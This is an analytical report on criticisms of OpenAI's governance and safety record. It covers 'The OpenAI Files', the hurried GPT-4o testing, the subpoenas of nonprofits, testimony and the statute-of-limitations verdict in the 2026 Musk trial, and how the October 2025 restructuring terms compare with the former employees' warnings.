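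According to another heading on the site, senior employees tried to remove Altman at each of the three companies he has run. The text underneath supports this for Loopt, his first company, where employees went to the board twice. For Y Combinator, the startup investor he led before OpenAI, it describes him as forced out but doesn't mention employees. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, has denied that it fired him.

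A mirrored copy of the front page gives 18 June 2025 as both the publication date and the date of the last update, and it lists no corrections.

### The profit cap

OpenAI had confirmed in May 2025 that it would remove the caps on investors' profits and explained why, so this claim does not depend on anonymous sources.

The site is less exact about what the caps were. It mentions "100x caps" on what investors could make, but that multiple applied to the first round. OpenAI negotiated later caps with its investors, and Altman said in 2021 that the figure was in "single digits now". A reader who takes 100x as the general rule will underestimate how much later investors could gain from the change. An investor with an 8x cap, for example, would start to benefit from its removal at much lower returns than one with a 100x cap.

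"The OpenAI Files" also says that OpenAI "admitted" making the changes to appease investors who wanted, among other things, unlimited returns. OpenAI's lawyers had written that funding depended on "near-term structure changes". This supports the claim of investor pressure, but the lawyers' phrase does not mention unlimited returns, and "appease" is the Files' own word.

The evidence for an earlier change to the cap is weaker. In 2023 *The Information* and then *The Economist* reported that OpenAI had changed its rules so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI did not publicly acknowledge this. If the increases compound, a cap of 100 would exceed 600 after ten years and 9,000 after twenty-five, and would eventually limit very little. Abolishing the cap in 2025 would then have been a smaller change than it looked. The operating agreement between the nonprofit and its subsidiary,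 which campaigners asked OpenAI to publish in August 2025, should show whether the reports were right.

### The testing of GPT-4o

The *Washington Post* first reported this in July 2024, in an article that the *Sun Journal* also carried. The article cited three people "familiar with the matter", who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. They said members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to speed through a new testing protocol so the company could release GPT-4o, the model that would power ChatGPT, in May. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three people said.

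A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, confirmed to the *Post* that the evaluations had taken place in a single week. The team member, who was also anonymous, called the timing "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its approach because this was "just not the best way to do it".

But he maintained that a week had been enough. The team had held practice runs beforehand and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. He had also agreed with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and other leaders that OpenAI would release an earlier, already tested version of the model if the tests found anything alarming. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said on the record that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and would allow more time in future.

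Both sides therefore agree that the testing was hurried but disagree about whether it was adequate. The site's summary, that OpenAI rushed its evaluations to meet deadlines, is fair about the hurry but leaves out the fallback plan, which matters in judging whether the testing was adequate. A company that has tested a recent version thoroughly and found a wide margin of safety may need only a short check of the final one. But OpenAI's own testing framework was supposed to cover the final model before release, and this was the company's first big chance to apply it.

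OpenAI's public *GPT-4o System Card* describes the evaluations and concludes that the model's voice feature did not meaningfully increase the catastrophic risks they tested for. That is evidence about the results, but the internal schedule and the scorecard sent to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would be better evidence of whether people had time to do the work properly.

The *Post* also quoted two former employees by name, though neither was directly describing the GPT-4o tests. William Saunders, who had resigned in February, before the tests, spoke of a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch, wrote a general complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

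Other outlets soon repeated the story. The Verge attributed the remark about the party to "an anonymous employee". The *Post* had been less specific, but the word "we" made this a reasonable inference. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* cited the same three sources. By June 2025 the claim had also appeared in the April letter and the Files, still based on the *Post*'s interviews.

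### What Sutskever and Murati reportedly said about Altman

The site's front page has a section called "Voices from Inside OpenAI". It quotes Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, as saying he didn't think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". It also quotes Murati as saying she doesn't "feel comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI".

Both quotations come from an article by the journalist Karen Hao in *The Atlantic* of 15 May 2025, and neither speaker published the words themselves. According to Nolan, Murati had made her remark to staff in 2023. The public learned of the remarks about two years later, when both speakers had left OpenAI. The site presents them in the same format as Leike's statement, which he posted on X himself. It names *The Atlantic* under each quotation, but a reader who is skimming may not notice that these remarks,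 unlike Leike's, are second-hand.

Another severe criticism in Nolan's article also comes from Hao. In her book *Empire of AI*, she reported that Dario and Daniela Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and went on to run its competitor Anthropic, had described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". Hao may well have had separate sources for each of these accounts, but outsiders have to rely on one journalist's checking for all three.

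Other records make it likely that Sutskever and Murati had serious doubts about Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting on his dismissal, says that Murati told board members she had doubts about his leadership, and that she, Toner and Sutskever began documenting his actions. Gizmodo, summarising a 2026 investigation by *The New Yorker*, reported that Sutskever sent secret memos to fellow directors. The board then compiled a document of about seventy pages alleging a "consistent pattern" of lying.

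A court has confirmed that at least one such memo exists. MLex (2025) reported that in October 2025 Gonzalez Rogers upheld an order for Sutskever to hand over a memo about Greg Brockman that the board had reviewed before dismissing Altman. These papers are good evidence that Sutskever had put serious complaints in writing, but they do not confirm the exact sentences in *The Atlantic*. A note made at the time would be more useful for that.

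Sutskever and Murati also signed the letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned. They could have signed despite earlier doubts about him, either because they had changed their minds or because they had decided that losing him would destroy the company. Readers of the two quotations should know about the letter, since quotations from 2023 under the heading "Voices from Inside OpenAI" can look like final judgments.

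OpenAI's main answer to the doubts about Altman was an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale. Fortune (2024) reported that the firm examined 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI, the review found that a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the previous board had led to his dismissal, and that his conduct did not require his removal. But OpenAI published only a summary, and Tech Brew, also drawing on *The New Yorker*, reported that the review never produced a written report. This makes the Files' request for a new investigation more reasonable. Witnesses at the 2026 trial later testified about Altman's honesty.

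### Directors with outside businesses

The OpenAI Files brings together potential conflicts of interest that are mostly a matter of public record. It highlights three directors, Bret Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Adam D'Angelo, who each ran a business that was a customer of OpenAI or could benefit from its growth. OpenAI counted directors as independent if they held no equity in the company, even if they had other interests of this kind.

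Reporters had raised the issue with Taylor, the board's chair, more than a year earlier. In February 2024 he launched Sierra, a company that builds AI chatbots for businesses, with $110 million from investors. Fortune (2024) asked whether this was compatible with his role at OpenAI, and noted that Reid Hoffman had left the board to avoid the appearance of such a conflict. Taylor promised to recuse himself whenever the two companies' interests might overlap.

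The OpenAI Files objected that OpenAI had announced no recusals from the restructuring decision. That is correct as worded, but a board can handle a recusal without announcing it. It is also not obvious that these directors needed to step aside. A customer has a direct interest in OpenAI's prices, but a less direct one in whether its investors' profits are capped. A director would have a more serious conflict if their business sold something that OpenAI would buy more of after raising new money. Board minutes and the directors' disclosures would show whether anyone had considered these conflicts.

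Altman had said that he had no financial stake in OpenAI. That could be true and still leave out something important, because he could gain from OpenAI's success through his other investments. According to Field, "The OpenAI Files" lists holdings including Retro Biosciences, Helion Energy, Reddit, Stripe, Rewind AI and Rain AI, all of which had some business with OpenAI or were in talks with it. But the list is a "best guess", and the size of each holding matters, since a small stake in Reddit would give him much less reason to favour a deal than a large one in a startup that depended on OpenAI.

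The OpenAI Startup Fund is a clearer case because a director, Toner, has complained about it specifically. She said Altman presented himself as a director with no financial interest without telling the board that he owned the fund. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* puts the fund's size at $175 million and reports Altman's reply that he did not benefit from it. Even if he did not, a board that relied on him for information would have had good reason to object to his failure to disclose his ownership.

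### The compilers' own position

The Midas Project was an advocate in the dispute. It says it works to "counter corporate propaganda", and in August 2025 it helped organise the open letter to OpenAI. The publishers stated on the site that they had received no funding, direction or help from Musk, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other competitor of OpenAI.

Some evidence supports this denial. Johnston told Field that the Midas Project's tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 for the previous year, and joked that if Musk were paying, "he'd have to be very thrifty about it". He also said his group had criticised xAI so harshly that it had made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison". The tax filing covers only the Midas Project, though, so the denial for the Tech Oversight Project rests mainly on the publishers' statement.

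The compilers' motives matter most in judging what they chose to include and their harsher descriptions of Altman. OpenAI could have corrected specific errors, but it declined to comment to Field and did not respond to Nolan. Its lawyers sought the compilers' correspondence two months later.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

On 19 August 2025 a man knocked on Johnston's door in Oklahoma with legal papers from OpenAI. Johnston was away, and he later received two subpoenas by email, one for himself and one for the Midas Project. They demanded evidence for OpenAI's lawsuit with Musk. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven subpoenaed nonprofits that had been critical of OpenAI, including Encode, the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The Tech Oversight Project had not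 reported receiving a subpoena by October.

OpenAI had complained of outside influence before. In its letter to California's attorney general that May, OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of "a campaign of harassment and misinformation". Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, explained the subpoenas in October in posts that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *OpenAI #15*. Kwon wrote that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and had filed a brief on Musk's side, so OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with a competitor. He said that other groups, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring.

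The list of requests to Encode, which Kwon published, gives some support to both sides. Six of the nine requests mainly concerned links to Musk or Meta, or the February bid for OpenAI. The other three had no such limit and covered the identity of all Encode's funders, everything it had about OpenAI's governance and structure, and everything it had about SB 53, a California bill on transparency at large AI companies. Kwon called the word "all" standard language that lawyers on both sides then negotiate down. Lawyers often do narrow such requests this way, but a group with three employees has to pay a lawyer or find one who will work for free, as Encode did.

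His explanation is also weaker for the Midas Project than for Encode. Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case, whereas Johnston said neither he nor his organisation had been involved in it. Johnston said he would have answered a question about Musk's money, but OpenAI also wanted to know who the group's other funders were and to see all its documents on the restructuring. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see the relevance to the lawsuit. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said her group had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

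Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's mission alignment team, wrote in a personal capacity that the subpoenas didn't "seem great" and that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career".

Critics have sometimes overstated the breadth of the court's ruling on a related matter. OpenAI wanted more evidence about Musk's bid, and its lawyers told the judge that their requests were targeted and would "span weeks, not years" (Malay Mail, 2025). A magistrate judge disagreed. Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, reported on 29 August that gathering evidence about the bid and any part Meta had played in it would have to wait. Field quoted the court's concern about the scope of what OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening".

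That covered part of what OpenAI had requested from Encode but did not settle whether a nonprofit had to hand over its correspondence about the restructuring. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the group had objected to the requests and OpenAI had never replied. In October, Kwon wrote that this stage of the case had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered, so the dispute seems to have ended without a ruling on the nonprofits' objections. He offered no evidence in his posts that Musk had funded Encode or the Midas Project.

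Johnston withheld most of the material OpenAI had requested, but he told Field that every insurer he approached afterwards had refused him legal cover, at least one of them because of the dispute. In an interview reported by Futurism, he said that OpenAI had asked for "every former employee we had spoken to and what we said to them". Some of those people had spoken to him in confidence while he was compiling the Files. Anyone thinking of helping a similar project would now have to consider that OpenAI might try to obtain their name.

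## A signatory's testimony at the 2026 trial

Rosie Campbell, one of the twelve former employees who signed the brief in Musk's lawsuit, testified for Musk in Oakland on 7 May 2026. OpenAI had not yet had a chance to question the signatories when Gonzalez Rogers refused the brief in 2025. At the trial, its lawyers cross-examined Campbell in front of a jury and got her to qualify her criticism of OpenAI in several ways, but press accounts don't suggest that she took back any of her main factual claims.

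### What Campbell told the jury

Campbell joined OpenAI in 2021 and left in 2024. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she testified that the company was "very research-focused" when she arrived and that people often talked about AGI and safety. "Over time it became more like a product-focused organization," she said.

Campbell worked on the AGI readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that the team worried particularly about a few companies controlling a disproportionate share of AI capability. OpenAI closed both this team and the superalignment team. It let their members look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell found none that would let her do the work she wanted. About half her team left, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in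 court*. She told the jury that OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission without the kind of work her team did, according to The Mendocino Voice.

She was well placed to describe this because she was on one of the teams and lost her job there when it closed. The closures' effect on safety is less certain, since a company can close a team and give its work to others. TechCrunch noted that OpenAI still publishes evaluations of its models and a safety framework, and that it hired a new head of preparedness from Anthropic in February 2026. But OpenAI declined to tell TechCrunch how it currently approaches AGI alignment. Figures for the staff and computing power devoted to long-term safety before and after 2024 would be better evidence than the closure of two teams.

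Campbell also testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. The board was an internal body, joint with Microsoft, responsible for reviewing OpenAI's models before release. Campbell said the model itself did not present a huge risk, but OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", with safety processes that people reliably followed.

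Kokotajlo had reported a similar complaint in 2024 as something that "some employees believed", and Microsoft had denied it. Campbell testified under oath, and her admission that the model was not very dangerous makes her more believable, since a witness who wanted to do as much damage as possible would probably have left it out. Because the model was low-risk, the missed review is evidence of a weak process, but it is not evidence that OpenAI or Microsoft exposed anyone to serious danger.

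Finally, she criticized the board. Two independent directors resigned after Altman's return in November 2023, and she worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". Her comparison is partly a matter of opinion, though anyone can compare the directors' careers.

### What cross-examination added

OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to say that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI, though she called this her "speculative opinion". The answer was awkward for Musk, who wanted to present himself as the defender of OpenAI's mission. It does little to weaken her criticism of OpenAI, because a company can neglect its own promises and still be more careful than a rival. It is more relevant to the April 2025 letter's argument that OpenAI's conduct gave the public little reason to prefer it to its competitors, since Campbell, a critic of OpenAI, tentatively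 preferred it to one of them.

Campbell had also signed the staff letter of November 2023 demanding Altman's return. She told the jury she had feared that without him OpenAI's staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She said she had understood that his return was the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate".

Campbell's explanation may be slightly less reliable because by 2026 she had a reason to play down her support for Altman, but Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, gave a very similar reason for backing his return. Even if Campbell had fully trusted Altman in 2023, that would hardly affect her account of how OpenAI changed, because the company closed her team the following year.

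Reports differ on what she said about money. According to TechCrunch, Campbell accepted that OpenAI probably needed significant funding to build AGI, but said that creating a superintelligent model without the right safety measures would not fit the mission she had signed up for. The Mendocino Voice instead reported that, when asked about computing power, she agreed OpenAI needed it to develop commercial products but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

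Campbell may have answered two different questions. Brockman said in 2019 that building AGI is not the mission itself. Someone who agrees can consistently believe that AGI is very expensive to build and that the mission might not require OpenAI to build it. The trial transcript would show whether Campbell drew this distinction herself.

Her concession about funding qualifies the brief more than her other answers do. The twelve signatories had objected to a change that OpenAI justified by its need for capital, and she agreed under oath that this need was probably real. But they had argued that the nonprofit should keep control, and a need for money does not by itself show that it should give up control. By May 2025, OpenAI itself was saying that it could offer investors a more familiar structure and leave the nonprofit in charge.

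These answers do not contradict her other claims that OpenAI became more focused on products, that it closed the two teams, or that a model reached users in India without the required review.

Her direct testimony poses a larger problem for the brief, because everything she complained about happened while the nonprofit controlled OpenAI. Her evidence supports the claim that commercial pressure was weakening OpenAI's commitment to safety, but it also suggests that nonprofit control did not prevent this. The signatories could reply that things would have been worse without nonprofit control, but nothing reporters quoted from her testimony tests that.

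Press accounts of Campbell's testimony also do not address many of the brief's claims. Campbell said she was attracted by OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity, which fits the signatories' account of recruitment. But that account was about nonprofit control, and a person can join for the mission without caring about the legal structure.

### One missed review or two

Campbell's account of the India release is easy to confuse with a separate accusation about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Tasha McCauley, a member of the board that dismissed Altman, discussed it in a recorded deposition. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, also raised it when he questioned David Schizer, a former Columbia Law School dean whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofits. Murati testified about a "new model" in her deposition, according to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety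 Review*.

| Testimony | Model | Alleged fault | Press account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell | GPT-4 | Microsoft released it in India through Bing before the safety board had evaluated it | TechCrunch |
| McCauley | GPT-4 Turbo | Altman wrongly said the legal department had told him it needed no review before its launch in India | *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* |
| Molo's questions to Schizer | GPT-4 | Microsoft tested a version that had not gone through the safety review | *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* |
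| Molo's questions to Schizer | GPT-4 Turbo | Altman released it without a review and falsely told others that it needed none | The Mendocino Voice |
| Murati | A new model | Altman was untruthful about whether it needed the board's review | Particle |

These were probably two incidents, one in which Microsoft released or tested a model without a review and another in which Altman allegedly gave a false reason for skipping a review. They involve different models, people and kinds of fault, and Molo seems to have asked Schizer about each. Only Business Insider's account of McCauley's testimony connects GPT-4 Turbo with India. Its writer or McCauley herself may have merged the two stories, or a launch of GPT-4 Turbo in India may have raised the same problem again. The safety board's records of when it reviewed each model would settle this.

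The second accusation is much more serious for Altman. A partner's failure to wait for a review might be carelessness or a misunderstanding, but a false statement about legal advice would give directors a reason to stop trusting him. None of the press accounts says that Campbell accused Altman of lying about the India release, so a reader who treats the incidents as one could mistake her for a witness to something she did not describe.

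Someone who launched the model at Microsoft or sat on the safety board would know first-hand what happened in India. Campbell worked at OpenAI during the relevant period, but reporters did not explain how she learned of the release. She may have seen internal records or heard about it from a colleague. Murati is the best witness in these accounts to what Altman said about GPT-4 Turbo, since he allegedly misled her personally. OpenAI's lawyers would know whether they had given the advice. McCauley could say what the board had learned, but some of that came from others.

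Schizer was paid to give an opinion on the assumption that Molo's facts were true, and had not witnessed either incident. He charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 so far. On Molo's facts, he said, a board could not accept a false claim that no review was necessary, even if the model turned out to be safe. "What matters is the process issue," he said. His testimony supports Campbell's view of why a missed review matters, but adds no evidence that a review was missed.

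### McCauley, Murati and Altman's denial

McCauley joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2018 and resigned after Altman's reinstatement in 2023. She said in her deposition that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She accused Altman of fostering a "culture of lying" that had spread to other leaders, and said his behaviour led to a crisis every few months. She also described concerns that he had not told the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT publicly or properly disclosed potential conflicts of interest.

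Her testimony helps explain how OpenAI could drift in the way Campbell described while a nonprofit board controlled it. McCauley said the board oversaw the business mainly through information from its managers, and the directors had lost confidence in that information. The board's legal power to stop a release was of little use if the directors did not know it was coming.

Murati was in a better position to observe Altman because she worked with him every day. She testified about the disputed safety review and also said that he told different people different things and undermined her role. She too had mixed loyalties, having supported his return because she thought the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart.

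The accounts of McCauley, Murati and Helen Toner, another former director, agree about Altman's lack of candour, but they are not fully independent. Toner testified that Murati and Ilya Sutskever had supplied the documentation behind the board's decision, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. McCauley recalled an email from Sutskever describing "dozens of pages of examples" of chaos and alleged lies. Where the two directors were repeating this material, their agreement with Murati adds little evidence, but they are separate witnesses to what Altman told them directly. Campbell's account of the safety teams is independent of the others, because she could see the changes to her own team without hearing about them from the board.

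Altman took the stand on 12 May and defended his honesty, according to Fortune (2026). He, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft had denied wrongdoing from the start and called Musk's claims harassment. The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo depends on whether anyone in the legal department told Altman that the model needed no review, which is a narrower question than whether he is honest. An email or note from the time would be better evidence on that question than several people's opinions of his character.

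### Limits on the safety evidence

On 25 March, Gonzalez Rogers used the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) to limit how much the jury could hear about safety.

OpenAI wanted to exclude Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and Musk's expert on AI safety. The judge allowed him to testify that AI is a transformative technology, that it poses substantial risks without further work on understanding and controlling it, and that companies have strong incentives to pursue AGI despite those risks. She barred his fourth opinion, that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody dealt with them adequately. Russell had cited other people's estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction, and Musk's side confirmed that he did not adopt them as his own. She ruled that an expert cannot simply pass on what others have said,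 and that the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed the opinion's value as evidence.

OpenAI objected that Russell offered no opinion on its own safety practices. The judge replied that his evidence could still help jurors decide whether OpenAI had broken charitable commitments to Musk by pursuing profit. But jurors could not learn what OpenAI had done from general testimony about AI, so they also needed witnesses like Campbell.

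The judge also excluded hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it says is true. She barred the passages of McCauley's deposition that quoted a *Wall Street Journal* article on Altman's dismissal, because neither McCauley nor any other witness had written the article. The judge allowed questions about an article that Toner and McCauley had written for *The Economist*.

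Under the same rule, the judge excluded a former executive's social media posts of 17 May 2024 about why he had left OpenAI. The order does not name him, but he was almost certainly Jan Leike. Musk argued that he needed the posts for another purpose, to show that he had no reason to discover OpenAI's commercial turn earlier. The judge pointed out that Musk had already concluded in 2023 that OpenAI had turned commercial, and had hired lawyers to investigate that year.

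A former employee could therefore bring a criticism before the jury by coming to court and answering questions about it, as Campbell did. The same complaint in a post or a newspaper could not be used to prove that it was true. Most of the safety criticisms in the April letter and The OpenAI Files came from sources of that kind.

The judge also excluded some of OpenAI's evidence. She did not let its witnesses testify that a prominent law firm had independently investigated Altman's dismissal, or tell the jury that the two attorneys general had not objected to the restructuring. In each case she wanted to avoid a separate dispute at trial over an inquiry that the other side could not properly test.

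### The verdict of 18 May

By the time the trial opened, Musk had narrowed his case to breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and he also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. Fortune (2026) explained beforehand that the nine jurors would give an advisory verdict, but Gonzalez Rogers would make the decision. If Musk won, she would then consider remedies.

On 18 May the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reported that the jurors took about 90 minutes and found that he had known as early as 2021 about the conduct he complained of. The judge adopted the finding at once, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support it and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

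Musk could not sue over harm he had suffered before a cut-off date, which varied by claim. According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), the first count had a cut-off in August 2021, the second in August 2022 and the third in November 2021. These dates fit time limits of two or three years, counted back from Musk's lawsuit of August 2024 and his expanded complaint that November.

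The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust or unjustly enriched itself. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal analysis, jurors first had to decide whether Musk had brought each claim too late, and the verdict form instructed them to skip the questions about breach and enrichment if he had. They found that both claims were too late, and the judge adopted the verdict in an order of 20 May.

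Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. They did not need to decide whether the former employees were telling the truth, whether Campbell was right about the safety teams or the India release, or whether McCauley and Murati were right about Altman. Campbell's evidence might have helped Musk on timing if it had persuaded the jurors that the real harm came after 2021, but they decided that he already knew enough by then.

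Both sides claimed more than the verdict supports. William Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, said it confirmed that the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jury had not ruled on Musk's motives. Musk wrote on X that the judge and jury had ruled only on "a calendar technicality", as CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported. They had indeed not reached the merits, but he also wrote that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, which the jury had not found.

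### Musk's appeal

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. He could not do so immediately because a party normally has to wait for a final judgment on the whole case, and other claims were still open. These included OpenAI's counterclaims and the antitrust claims by Musk and xAI against OpenAI and Microsoft. On 19 May he asked Gonzalez Rogers for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, which Rule 54(b) of the federal civil procedure rules allows if there is no good reason for delay.

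Mondaq reported some time after 10 August that she had not granted one and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal. The appeal in the International Business Times headline is in a different case, xAI's trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI, and the trial Infobae reports for March 2027 is in a separate antitrust lawsuit in Texas.

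An appeal would first have to address the finding that Musk sued too late. If he won on that point, the appeals court would probably send the case back for a decision on the merits, which nobody has yet decided. The parties may also settle first. On 1 July, Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor to mediate all the claims that have no final judgment. The talks are confidential, and Proctor has to tell the court only whether they took place and whether they resolved the case.

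## How the warnings compare with the final restructuring terms

On 5 May 2025, eighteen days after the April letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business, abandoning the part of its plan that the former employees had most opposed. On 28 October it completed a restructuring on that basis, under conditions that the attorneys general of Delaware and California had negotiated. The nonprofit kept much more power than the December 2024 plan would have left it, but less than it had held since 2019.

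### The reversal of May 2025

The key difference between the revised plan and the old one was that the nonprofit would control the new PBC (SiliconANGLE, 2025). OpenAI would still replace its capped-profit structure with ordinary shares. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, called the result "extremely close" to the existing structure, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. Altman said it worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us". SoftBank's finance chief said on an earnings call that "nothing has really changed" from SoftBank's perspective.

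These remarks are hard to reconcile, because if the new structure was nearly the same as the old one, investors who had demanded a change should have been unhappy with it. Perhaps they cared more about getting ordinary shares and ending the profit caps than about who appointed the directors, or expected the nonprofit to use its control sparingly.

In May, OpenAI had not promised that the mission would outrank profit in any of the PBC's decisions. But before the deal closed, it issued a statement that put the nonprofit's stake at more than $100 billion and said the PBC's charter would establish that "safety decisions must always be guided by this mission".

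### The terms of October 2025

The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 27 October, and Delaware issued its statement of no objection the next day. Neither side can end the California memorandum without the other's written consent. A San Francisco court would hear any dispute.

Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake worth about $130 billion. That was 26% of the company. Microsoft received 27%, according to Fortune (2025). The nonprofit therefore has too few ordinary shares to outvote everyone else, and its control comes from a special class of stock, Class N. As long as it holds this stock, it alone can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. Without the nonprofit's consent, the PBC cannot change its mission, sell material assets or, with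 some exceptions for acquisitions, create other shares that vote on directors. Only the nonprofit's own board can decide to give up the Class N stock.

Other shareholders can also remove directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes that this takes a two-thirds vote of the shareholders, who cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. But if the nonprofit voted its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it.

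The PBC's directors must balance the mission against shareholders' interests on most questions, but its certificate of incorporation requires them to consider only the mission on safety and security. This rule covers everything the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee decides, but it is unclear what else it covers. It surely applies to the release date of a risky model. The organisers of the April letter regretted that it did not explicitly cover lobbying, where commercial interests might also conflict with the mission.

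The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the board of the public benefit corporation (PBC). The committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can stop a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. California also required a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published that contract or the September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's authority.

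The restructuring removed the profit caps, and OpenAI states that all stockholders now share proportionally in any increase in the company's value. This is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well and worse if it succeeds on the scale its founders imagined. Suppose that, under the caps, investors and staff could together have taken $500 billion before the nonprofit received anything. If OpenAI eventually paid out $400 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, while a 26% stake would bring it $104 billion. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4.5 trillion under the caps but only $1.3 trillion from the stake. The nonprofit would receive the same amount under either arrangement if OpenAI paid out about $676 billion.

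The nonprofit also holds a warrant, a right to additional shares, which takes effect if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant would provide, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the lost upside it replaces. The organisers worried that the warrant would tempt the nonprofit to favour speed when the public needed caution. The deadline gives the nonprofit a reason to want growth soon, in addition to the interest any large shareholder has in growth.

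### The six safeguards against the final terms

The April letter from Not For Private Gain (2025) listed six safeguards that the December plan threatened. Clause numbers below refer to California's memorandum.

| Safeguard | Result | Deciding term |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Kept in part | Clause 8: directors consider only the mission on safety and security, but balance interests elsewhere |
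| Leaders owe a duty to that purpose, and the attorneys general can enforce it | Kept in part | Clause 5: the nonprofit's directors owe this duty, but clause 8 extends it to the PBC's directors only on safety and security |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the rest | Lost | No clause preserves the caps; all stockholders share proportionally |
| Commitment to a majority-independent board | Kept | Clause 15: most PBC directors must be independent, in the PBC board's own judgement |
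| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Lost | No clause reserves AGI; clause 13 gives the nonprofit access to technology |
| Stop-and-assist commitment | Kept in part | Clause 4: the PBC must publish the Charter, whose principles it will use |

The second row is the most complicated. Under the old structure the nonprofit managed the whole business, so the attorneys general could in principle question any decision that harmed the mission. They can now act if the nonprofit's directors misuse their powers, for example by keeping a PBC director who undermines the mission, or if OpenAI breaks the agreements. It is much harder for them to challenge an ordinary commercial decision by the PBC. But they may watch OpenAI more closely than before. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and the nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees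 to a change of control or a change to the PBC's mission.

Microsoft's rights used to exclude AGI, which left OpenAI free to decide that AGI should not be a commercial product. OpenAI has clearly lost that freedom, because Microsoft now has access to its technology, including AGI models, until 2032. The nonprofit can use the PBC's research, models and staff without paying when it reasonably needs them, but that does not let it decide who else may use them.

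The organisers scored the stop-and-assist commitment more generously, with an unqualified "Yes". The Delaware Department of Justice partly supports that score, because it describes the Charter as the set of principles by which the PBC will carry out its mission. OpenAI has kept the commitment, but it now has less legal force. The agreement governing the old company put the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit, while the PBC's certificate of incorporation, as the organisers acknowledged, does not include the commitment.

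### Why the warnings are hard to score

The April signatories warned that if OpenAI carried out its plan at the time, the nonprofit would lose control of the business and the public would lose its protection. OpenAI never carried out that plan, so nobody can observe what would have followed, but this does not make the warning false.

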